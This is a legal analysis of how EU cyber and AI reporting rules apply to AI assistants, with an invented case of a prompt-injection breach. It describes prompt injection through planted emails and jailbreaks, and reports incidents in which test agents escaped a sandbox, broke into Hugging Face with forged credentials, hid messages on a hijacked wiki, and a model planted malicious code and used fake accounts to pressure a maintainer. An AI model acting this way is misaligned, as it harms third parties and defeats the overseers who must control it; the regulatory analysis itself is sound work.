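Manufacturers that miss a deadline may not face fines under the Act yet, because the preamble does not list the rules on fines among the parts that start early. According to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a software vendor's guide, the maximum fine for breaching the essential security requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities will not be able to fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

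### Who receives the report

The manufacturer reports once, through the Single Reporting Platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The report goes to the coordinating CSIRT, or incident response team, of the country where the manufacturer mainly makes its decisions about product security, and ENISA normally sees it at the same time. At the end of July, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting said the platform was still in testing and would be running by 11 September.

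A manufacturer with no main establishment in the EU also reports to one CSIRT. This is the CSIRT in the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, of its main importer, its main distributor or its largest group of users. The manufacturer therefore does not have to notify every affected country, whereas Italy's data protection authority said OpenAI had to do so under the GDPR.

The CSIRT that first receives the report must pass it without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is available. In exceptional circumstances it can hold the report back for as long as strictly necessary, for example because the manufacturer expects to have a fix shortly or is still coordinating disclosure with a researcher. The manufacturer can ask for a delay, but the CSIRT decides. If it does delay, it must immediately tell ENISA why and when it intends to share the report.

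In rarer cases even ENISA receives only an outline of the product and the exploit. This requires the manufacturer to indicate that attackers have used the flaw only in the first CSIRT's country, that sharing the details would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing them would create an imminent high risk. If ENISA suspects a danger to the whole EU market, it must recommend that the CSIRT release the full report, but it cannot order this.

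### Products already on sale

The reporting duty applies to products sold before the Act took effect, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that manufacturers must report exploited flaws only once they know about them, so they need not search their old products for such flaws.

According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer need not report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026. If it knew about the flaw before that date but learns of an attack later, it must report. Suppose a company repaired a flaw like EchoLeak in 2025 and discovers in December 2026 that someone had exploited it. The company could argue that it need not report the attack, because Article 14 covers a vulnerability "contained in the product" and the repaired product no longer contains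 one. That argument would fail if some customers still ran an old version.

### Which AI systems count as products

The Commission approved its guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. It can't formally adopt the guidance until the text is available in every EU language, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA* on the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The guidance contains 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*. It isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

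The guidance's examples of remote processing are a banking app, a smart thermostat, an e-reader, an industrial robot and a cellular network. Applying the guidance to AI therefore requires some inference, and only some of the conclusions are settled.

| How the AI reaches its user | Does the Act apply? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Installed app, with the same company's model in the cloud | Yes, probably to both | Settled for the app, less so for the systems behind it |
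| Installed app, with another company's model in the cloud | To the app, probably not to the model | Unsettled if the model was customised for the app |
| Chatbot used only in a browser | No | Settled in the guidance, but not by a court |
| Model built into a connected device | Yes, unless the product is excluded | Settled |
| Open-weight model offered free | Lighter duties, full duties or none | Unsettled |

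An installed app's cloud model counts as part of the product if the processing happens at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed and developed the processing software or was responsible for its development. An email assistant that cannot write a summary without its maker's cloud model seems to meet all three conditions.

It is harder to say how much of the cloud system counts. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025) called this a "long-debated question" and asked for urgent clarification. Sorena's *Remote data processing solutions* summarises the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, which included only the parts that interact directly with the product and store or process data it needs. For the banking app, this could include the interface that the app calls but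 not a separate account ledger. If the final guidance uses the same test, a developer might argue that its model is excluded because, like the ledger, it sits behind an interface. The argument seems weak, because the model processes the user's request. The computers that trained the model are more likely to be excluded, since Orrick reports that the final guidance excludes internal systems such as those for building software.

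Many assistants run on a model rented from another company. The preamble excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so the rented model is probably not part of the product. The assistant's maker must still report if an attacker exploits the way its app connects that model to an inbox. If the model's developer tuned a version to the instructions of the assistant's maker, the maker might be responsible for that version's development, and the version could then count as part of its product.

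Under the guidance, software that runs remotely and that people merely access counts as a service, so a browser-only chatbot falls outside the Act. A browser extension is a product because it runs on the user's computer. NIS 2 may cover the company behind the chatbot, but usually not if the company is small. A small company that offers its assistant only through a web page can therefore fall outside both laws, while a competitor of the same size with a downloadable app must report exploited flaws.

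The duty to report is less clear when one cloud model serves both an app and a web page and attackers have hijacked only the web version. Reporting would be safer, because the cloud model is part of the app and Article 14 refers to exploitation of the vulnerability "in a system", without requiring that the system be a customer's copy of the app. The developer could still argue that nobody has exploited the product.

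A model inside a smart speaker or a connected toy is the simplest case, because the whole device is the product. A device maker that bought the model from someone else must report an exploited flaw in the model only if attackers have used that flaw in its own device. The Act excludes some products that have their own rules, including medical devices and type-approved vehicles. It therefore usually doesn't cover a program that sorts X-rays, even though a flaw in such a program can do more harm than one in a toy.

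### Open-weight models offered free

Offering a model free of charge does not by itself exempt its developer. The Act is more lenient towards free and open-source software, but only if the source code is openly shared and the licence lets anyone freely use, modify and redistribute it. Many developers publish weights without the training code or data, or forbid certain uses. A model with a restrictive licence may not qualify, and its developer could then have a manufacturer's full duties if it released the model as part of its business.

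Because the Act defines software as computer code, a developer could also argue, as under China's rules, that weights alone are not software at all. That argument would be weaker if the developer also published the code needed to run them.

Even a model that qualifies as open source may be on the market if its developer makes money from it. Orrick explains that charging for the software counts, and using free software to earn money from other products or services can too, but offering optional paid support does not. If a company gives away a small model and sells access to a larger one, it might be using the free model to attract customers, which could put that model on the market. Or the free model might be what the guidance calls a community version, which is not on the market even if a nearly identical paid version is.

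If the free model is not on the market, the company may still be an open-source steward, an organisation that provides sustained support for open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards need a cybersecurity policy and must cooperate with the authorities. According to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, a steward that contributes engineering work must also report exploited vulnerabilities it learns about. A company that keeps improving its open model would probably have to report, although authorities cannot fine stewards. A company that published a model once and stopped working on it would probably have no such duty. Only companies that build the model into their own products would then have to report.

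### When a jailbreak or prompt injection is "actively exploited"

The clearest AI case is a prompt injection in which an attacker sends a stranger an email that makes the recipient's installed assistant forward private correspondence. The attacker is malicious, neither the user nor the vendor gave permission, and confidentiality has been breached. The manufacturer must report the flaw once it has reliable evidence, such as the planted email and a log of the assistant's response, even if there is only one victim.

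An unsuccessful attempt does not require a report because, under the preamble, active exploitation involves a security breach that results from a malicious actor using the flaw. The phishing emails that Barracuda described in October would therefore require a report only if there was evidence that an assistant had complied, though a manufacturer may report such attempts voluntarily. Flaws found in good-faith testing do not require a report either, so a researcher who hijacks their own assistant and tells the vendor does not trigger the 24-hour deadline.

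A person who jailbreaks a model on their own computer isn't engaging in active exploitation, whatever the model produces, because they own the system and so have the owner's permission. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor owns the system and may forbid jailbreaks in its terms. A malicious user could then meet the wording of the definition of active exploitation, if the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability at all.

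The preamble's reference to a security breach suggests that such a jailbreak is still not reportable if it only produces forbidden text. But the preamble only guides interpretation of the definition, and no court has ruled on the point. The answer would change if the user's jailbreak exposed other customers' chats or ran commands on the vendor's servers. If an employee tricked the company's assistant into revealing salary files, that would also come much closer to meeting the definition, because the employer owns the system and had not given permission.

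The Act also leaves unclear how many reports one weakness requires. If the vulnerability is the model's general tendency to follow planted text, a manufacturer that knew before September 2026 that attackers were exploiting it could argue that it never has to report prompt injection. If each working attack path is a separate vulnerability, the manufacturer must report each new path that attackers use. The second reading makes more sense, because otherwise the weakness that attackers use most would produce the fewest reports. But it could require many reports, and the Act does not say how different two planted emails must be to count as separate paths.

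### The duties that start in December 2027

From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must assess a product's security risks before selling it and may not sell it with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. One that can be used only in a laboratory might not qualify, but one that lets an attacker hijack an email assistant on one attempt in fifty probably would, because an attacker can easily send many emails.

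According to Orrick, the guidance accepts that manufacturers cannot eliminate all risk, but it does not let them use their own appetite for risk to decide how much is acceptable. If they cannot reduce a risk enough, they may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. For an assistant that reads emails from strangers, that could mean removing its ability to send mail without the user's approval.

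Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but the Act sets stricter rules for certain "important" products, including standalone browsers. The maker of an AI browser would need an outside assessment unless it followed a relevant harmonised standard or an accepted equivalent. The maker of an ordinary email assistant usually would not need one.

The duties continue after sale for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. During that time the manufacturer must:

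- test and review the product effectively and regularly
- run a coordinated disclosure policy and offer a contact for reporting flaws that isn't only an automated tool, such as a chatbot
- fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates free of charge
- report a flaw in a component to whoever makes or maintains it, and share any fix it has developed

Under the guidance, manufacturers cannot just repeat the same tests unchanged and must review whether new threats call for new ones. This is particularly important for AI because a model that passes last year's collection of planted emails can still fail when the wording changes. How often to test depends on the product's risk.

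Updates are another difficulty. Under the preamble, manufacturers should provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. A software company can often patch a few lines of code, but retraining a model to resist an attack may also change how it answers unrelated questions. An update that increases security risk in a way the manufacturer did not foresee can count as a "substantial modification", which makes the product legally new and requires a fresh assessment. Anthropic's tests showed that a newer model can resist prompt injection less well than an older one, so replacing the model inside an assistant could count as a substantial modification, as could letting the assistant make payments.

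The duty to report upstream should help model developers learn how their models fail in other companies' products. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer need not report a flaw if it can confirm that the component's maker already knows about it. Every developer knows that language models can follow planted instructions, so the duty will be useful only if manufacturers report specific new attacks. It is also unclear whether a model rented over the internet is a "component", because the manufacturer never receives a copy to build into its product.

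The standards for these duties are still being prepared. A draft timetable from July 2026 set a deadline of 31 October 2026 for the two main standards, on secure development and vulnerability handling, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. The last of about 41 standards are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the duties start.

### How Article 12 connects the Act to the AI Act

Some high-risk AI systems are also products under the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 12 spares their makers from proving the same security twice. Such a system is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act if three conditions hold:

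- the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements
- the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet them too
- its EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires

A vendor might sell a program that ranks job applicants and that employers install on their own computers. Under the Act's preamble, the vendor's risk assessment must cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. If the vendor shows that the program adequately resists hidden text in CVs and meets the other conditions, it need not prove its cybersecurity again under the AI Act. It must still show separately that the program ranks people accurately and handles accidental errors, such as a badly scanned CV, because Article 12 does not cover accuracy or robustness.

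The third condition limits how much work this saves. A vendor cannot use a general certificate of good software security to avoid testing for attacks on its model. It still has to work out what Article 15 means by an appropriate level of cybersecurity, which the delayed AI standards were supposed to define.

Whether Article 12 applies also depends on how the vendor delivers its system. If employers use the same recruiting program only through a browser, it is generally not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the vendor must prove its cybersecurity directly under the AI Act. Vendors of medical AI that the Cyber Resilience Act excludes must do the same.

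The AI Act's procedure normally determines who checks the system. But if that procedure would let the maker of an "important" or "critical" product do its own assessment, the maker must use the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure for the cybersecurity part, which may require an outside assessor.

The Digital Omnibus on AI copied the rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. The European Union states in the Omnibus's preamble that this should not change how the two laws interact. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* dates the new provision to 2 August 2026, but the provision has little practical use until the high-risk rules start. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements apply. The Commission also plans guidelines on how the two acts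 fit together, according to a document published by IPEX, the EU parliaments' information exchange.

### The danger of collecting unpatched flaws

In 2023, while the Act was still a draft, dozens of security specialists objected to the 24-hour deadline in an open letter. A manufacturer can rarely fix a flaw in a day, so government agencies across Europe would hold information about unfixed flaws. The specialists feared that intelligence services would use this information or that hackers would steal it. They also warned that early reports could disrupt researchers and manufacturers working together on a fix.

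The final Act partly answers this objection. The Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) would have sent every report to ENISA first, which would then have forwarded it to national CSIRTs. Under the final version, a national CSIRT receives the report and can delay sharing it. ENISA must protect the platform and tell the CSIRTs and the Commission about any security incident that affects it. If a flaw has no fix or mitigation, officials may share information about it only with those who need to know, under strict security protocols. The early notices call for general information, not a working exploit.

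The EU's collection should be much smaller than China's, because the EU requires reports only of flaws that attackers already use. There is a strong case for warning other countries about those flaws, since at least one attacker knows the method and customers may be able to protect themselves. But a flaw that one criminal group has used against a few victims is still valuable to an intelligence service that had not heard of it. Articles 14 to 17, which govern the reports, do not expressly ban governments from using the reports for their own hacking.

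A CSIRT's power to delay sharing a report also suits AI poorly, because it works best when the manufacturer expects a patch within days. For a prompt injection with no complete fix, the CSIRT would have to choose between withholding a warning for months and circulating an attack method that still works.

It will be hard to judge from official statistics whether the reports do more good than harm. ENISA has until September 2028 to send its first analysis of trends in them to a group of national officials. The Act does not require that analysis to be published, or reports about AI to be counted separately.

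## 2026: the first incidents to test the AI reporting duties

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the European Commission, but experts disagree about whether the AI Act required it to. That depends on whether the Act covers models that are not on sale and how much harm counts as serious. An Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a British government test that month, which raised similar questions. The AI Office has since questioned both companies.

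### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. To see their full abilities, it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models had escaped this environment and taken answers to the test from Hugging Face's production database.

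OpenAI states in its technical report that agents using two of its models ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and limited internal data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

There had been earlier warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in July did not recognise the messages' significance.

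| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads back to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | OpenAI's security team and, a day later, the service's developer, JFrog |
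| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own models | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

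Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before these became public. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission within about a day of discovering its models' role. In Anthropic's similar incident, some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

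OpenAI also told JFrog about the flaws in JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents had used. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty did not apply because it did not start until September. If the same thing happened now, JFrog would have to decide whether a model that acts without human direction is a "malicious actor", because the Act's definition of active exploitation requires one. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

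### Whether the AI Act covered the models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules, since the test was internal and the model unreleased. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI's incident was reportable, although similar ones in future may not be.

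GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is a good reason to prefer Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion. The exemption covers only testing before release, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that this model was a released product available in Europe. OpenAI could reply that it tested a version without the safeguards customers get, but Article 55 regulates models, and switching off the filters around a model does not obviously create a new model.

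If the research model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would be much weaker. MLex (2026) reports that the exemption excludes real-world testing, but that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data and check compliance. OpenAI intended to keep its test closed, so a regulator would have to argue that the test's actual effects matter more than OpenAI's intent.

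Küsters reads Article 55's reporting duty as applying only to models on the market, even if the exemption did not exist. The article itself provides some evidence against this reading, because it requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But that could mean only the development of models they later sell. Under the current text, a company could plausibly argue that it need not report a break-in by a model it keeps entirely to itself.

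### Whether the harm was serious

Of the harms that make an incident serious under the Act, only serious harm to property and a breach of fundamental-rights obligations seem relevant here. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the company contained the attack. It lost control of private code and had to repair its systems, but whether copying data harms "property" is debatable. OpenAI might have to report a breach of fundamental-rights obligations if the agents took personal data, but OpenAI's account mostly describes code, credentials and test datasets.

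The question is easier to answer under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, because the Code separately lists serious cybersecurity breaches. Agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of another company's servers, which seems serious by any ordinary standard. A company that had not signed the Code could still rely on the Act's narrower list. This is a practical concern because Meta refused to sign, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) names it among the companies whose models were involved in recent hacking incidents.

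The causal link is clear for the incident as a whole, because the agents broke in themselves and the Act covers harm that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. The link is weaker if only the released model counts. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents ran code on one server and copied small amounts of private data, some of it into a public dataset, while the research model carried out the main attack. OpenAI could argue that the released model's share was too small to be serious.

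A regulator could answer that GPT-5.6 Sol contributed indirectly to the rest, since its agents used the same message board as the research model's agents. Latham & Watkins reports that an indirect link is enough under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems. That guidance does not govern Article 55, but the Act uses one definition of a serious incident for both duties, so requiring a closer link under Article 55 would be odd.

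### When the deadline began

OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its models were involved. The Code gives five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI had until 25 July. If its early briefing counted as a report, OpenAI reported well before the deadline.

A stricter regulator might count the deadline from 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had compromised its own internal service. The report would then have been due on 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had already resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI could reasonably object that a breach of one internal tool, with no outside victim yet, was not serious enough to report. But if that objection holds, the authorities would not have heard about the problem while they could still have helped prevent the larger attack.

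It is also unclear whose knowledge starts the deadline. A team at OpenAI had seen part of the problem in May, but the people responsible for incident response did not understand it in July. If the deadline starts only when senior staff know, a company with poor internal communication gets more time than one that passes warnings on quickly.

The Commission probably could not have fined OpenAI for reporting late in July, because its powers to investigate and fine began only in August, as Tech Policy Press notes.

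### Whether California required a report

American state law is even less certain. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require harm that did not occur here, so only the remaining category, which covers models that deceive their developers, could apply.

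Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was not designed to make them do so. This category also requires that the incident show a materially increased catastrophic risk. They doubted this most, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was injured. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

They wrote in July, before OpenAI published its technical report. That report supports the argument that the incident involved deception, since it describes agents using forged administrator credentials on OpenAI's network. OpenAI's August statement called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which makes it harder to argue that the incident revealed no additional risk. A cautious lawyer might now advise reporting a similar event in California, but the law still doesn't clearly require it.

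Only California's law was in force at the time. Reports under it are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI sent one.

### Misconduct without grave harm

Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents did less damage. In the spring, agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months, used it to pass messages to one another, and left about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when it had done so.

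Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the wiki incident does not obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and unwanted posts on a disused website are not close to serious harm to property. This argument is convincing for the wiki, but it does not apply to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents broke into a working company's servers and took private data.

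Hennis also explains why a company might report an incident even if it doubts it has to. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had just said that the industry needed better disclosure. Relying on a narrow definition a few days later would have looked bad.

However, OpenAI may not have reported the wiki incident at all. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* stated on 18 September that it had not. The two outlets seem to be relying on the same Commission remarks from early September. No report is public, so readers cannot check.

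Euractiv focused on another incident, at RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. The Commission said it knew about the incident but had received no formal report. Euractiv's headline presents the lack of a report as a violation, although Euractiv acknowledges in the article that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one.

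On the known facts, OpenAI's position on RubyGems is defensible, because an attempted attack that harms nobody is not on the Act's list. But in the wiki and RubyGems incidents, agents acted outside their tasks in the months before the Hugging Face incident, and a regulator would want to know that.

The Code partly deals with such events by requiring signatories to take account of "near misses", a term the Act does not use. Hennis finds the term in three of the Code's measures, including one that requires a company to reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. A signatory may therefore have to study a near miss and update its documents, but have no deadline for reporting it to the AI Office.

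### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

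The institute had no duty to report under Article 55 because it was an evaluator, and the article applies only to providers. Anthropic could still have to report an incident in someone else's test, because the duty under the Code depends on whether the company's model was involved, regardless of who was running it. The five-day deadline would have applied if the malicious code had caused a serious breach.

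Whether the testing exemption applied depends on whether Anthropic had already put Mythos 5 on the EU market. If it had not, this case would look more like real-world testing than OpenAI's supposedly closed evaluation did, because of the open internet connection. But the exemption hardly matters if there was no harm, since an attempt to plant malicious code is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed results.

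California's definition would not cover the test either, because it includes only deception of the developer, and the model used fake accounts to deceive a project's maintainer. The maintainer had the most immediate reason to want a warning, but none of these reporting rules requires anyone to give one. In Britain, the government already knew because the institute is part of it. A private evaluator that had the same experience would apparently have no general duty to tell the government.

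The institute's later work is a reason to collect reports of such attempts. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often. When asked separately, it had often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

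### Whether to widen the duty

Küsters proposes that the Commission explain, through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism, how companies should report serious incidents that happen in tests before release. He compares AI testing with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights. The comparison fits because developers remove safeguards for their most demanding tests, and may do so with models more capable than any they sell.

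Arnold and Llerena want American laws to also cover unreleased models, and to require reports of model theft and loss of control even if nobody has been harmed. They object that current definitions require a company to know how dangerous an event was before reporting it, although regulators need the reports to find that out.

A wider reporting duty could discourage testing, since a company that had to report every strange action might run fewer tests or make them easier. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for testing, allowing periodic reports for less urgent events, and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. This would work better than treating every escape as an emergency. A developer could include an agent's visit to a forbidden web page in a quarterly summary, but should have to report an agent's break-in at another company within days, whether or not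 it plans to sell the agent.

If the exemption in Article 2(8) covers escaped models, legislators would have to amend the AI Act to fix that, because guidance cannot override the article. An amendment would take longer than issuing guidance.

### The AI Office's questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, dated 24 August, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak. The Commission did not name the companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

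Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. In October, Virkkunen said the requests to the most advanced developers covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

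OpenAI and Anthropic had each voluntarily given the AI Office documents. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. It is unclear whether those requests were part of the August round. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping human control and becoming harder to monitor.

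By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission doesn't assume it has heard about all of them.

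Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation, but a request for information is not a formal proceeding that could end in a fine. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how the Commission opens and runs such proceedings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission does not appear to have opened one against either company, and it could still decide that the exemption for testing prevents it from doing so.

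Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to use the AI Office's full powers, including fines and the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers tell it, since the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. The AI Office can run its own tests on a model, but it needs a company's logs to reconstruct an incident inside that company.

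Outsiders have even less information. OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face incident and had two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour. This gave the public far more detail than the law required. Independent researchers were the first to notice the activity in the wiki and RubyGems cases. The AI Office now has a tool for whistleblowers, which may bring it information that a company leaves out of a report or never reports.

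## December 2026: one flaw followed through overlapping deadlines

After a single attack on an AI email assistant, a company may have to send European authorities five reports in three days, none of them under an AI statute. The case below is invented, but its deadlines come from the rules that apply in December 2026.

A Dublin company with 80 employees sells an AI email assistant to the public as a phone app and in the browser. Both versions use the same cloud software, which the company wrote around a rented model. At 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, an engineer discovers from logs that planted emails made the assistant forward private correspondence to an attacker. The attacker has taken personal data from 4,000 users across both versions, some of them in California.

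The company decides how to process its customers' emails, so it is the controller under the GDPR. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers the phone app and probably the cloud software behind it. The company is also large enough for NIS 2 and probably counts as a cloud provider. Ireland missed the 2024 deadline to pass a law implementing NIS 2, so the NIS 2 entries below assume one is now in force.

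### The reports due from Monday morning

If the engineers have a working filter on Wednesday 9 December, the company owes these reports:

| Deadline | Report | Trigger | Recipient | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 8 Dec, 09:00 | CRA early warning | An attacker exploited a flaw in the app | Irish CSIRT and ENISA | The exploitation, and the EU countries where the app is available |
| Tue 8 Dec, 09:00 | NIS 2 early warning | A significant incident at a cloud service | Irish CSIRT or competent authority | Whether the company suspects malice, and whether other countries may be affected |
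| Thu 10 Dec, 09:00 | CRA notification | The same exploited flaw | Irish CSIRT and ENISA | Nature of the flaw and exploit, measures taken, advice for users |
| Thu 10 Dec, 09:00 | NIS 2 notification | The same incident | Irish CSIRT or competent authority | First assessment of severity and impact |
| Thu 10 Dec, 09:00 | GDPR breach notification | A personal-data breach that may put people at risk | Data Protection Commission | Kinds of data, approximate numbers of people and records, likely consequences, remedies |
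| Without undue delay | GDPR notice | A high risk to people | The people whose data leaked | What happened, likely consequences, remedies |
| No fixed hour | CRA notice and, where appropriate, NIS 2 notice | The exploited flaw, and likely harm to the service | Affected users | The flaw or incident, and how users can protect themselves |
| Wed 23 Dec | CRA final report | The filter became available on 9 December | Irish CSIRT and ENISA | Severity, impact, details of the fix, anything known about the attacker |
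| Wed 6 Jan 2027 | California breach notice | Theft of listed kinds of data | Affected Californians | What happened and which listed data leaked |
| 15 days after that notice | Copy to the state | More than 500 Californians must receive the notice | California's attorney general | A sample of the notice |
| Sun 10 Jan 2027 | NIS 2 final report | One month after the notification | Irish CSIRT or competent authority | Likely cause and remedies |

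A 1971 EU regulation on counting time excludes the hour in which an event happens, so a lawyer could argue for a deadline of 10:00 instead of 09:00. Relying on the extra hour would be unwise.

The company may have to notify many more than 4,000 people under the GDPR, because the stolen emails also contain information about people who wrote to the users. To find out whom it must notify under California law, the company has to search the emails for the kinds of data that the law lists.

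### Duties that do not apply

Several other laws look relevant but do not require a report here:

- Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and an ordinary email assistant is not one. The high-risk rules have not started anyway.
- Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The company only rents a model.
- California's frontier-AI law covers developers that train very large models. The similar laws in New York and Illinois start in January.
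- DORA and New York's Part 500 cover financial firms.
- The SEC's disclosure rule covers listed companies, and this one is private.
- CIRCIA, the American law on critical infrastructure, has no final rule yet.

The company probably does not have to file a second CRA report for a "severe incident", since the attacker exploited the product without tampering with its development or updates. It also does not yet have to tell the model's developer, because the duty to report flaws to suppliers starts in December 2027. It should tell the developer anyway, since the same emails may work on other companies' assistants.

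### When the company became aware

The deadlines under three laws start at 09:00 on Monday because the Commission wants "becoming aware" to have a consistent meaning. Orrick reports that the CRA guidance links the test of reasonable certainty to the 2024 regulation on cloud providers under NIS 2 and to the GDPR's breach guidelines. A user's complaint on Saturday would not have started the deadlines, but the company could not gain time by leaving it unread, because it must assess such warnings promptly.

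Despite the shared meaning, the deadlines can start running at different times, because each law concerns a different fact. The company might know at 09:00 that an attacker had hijacked the assistant but confirm only at 14:00 that personal data had leaked. It could then argue that its GDPR notification was due at 14:00 on Thursday. That argument is weak for emails, because they almost always contain personal data.

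The company also needs its own evidence of when it became aware of the exploited flaw. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that ENISA's reporting platform opened on 11 September without a working field for this time. A dated note from the engineer would help, provided the company gives the same time to every authority.

### If a researcher found the flaw and nobody exploited it

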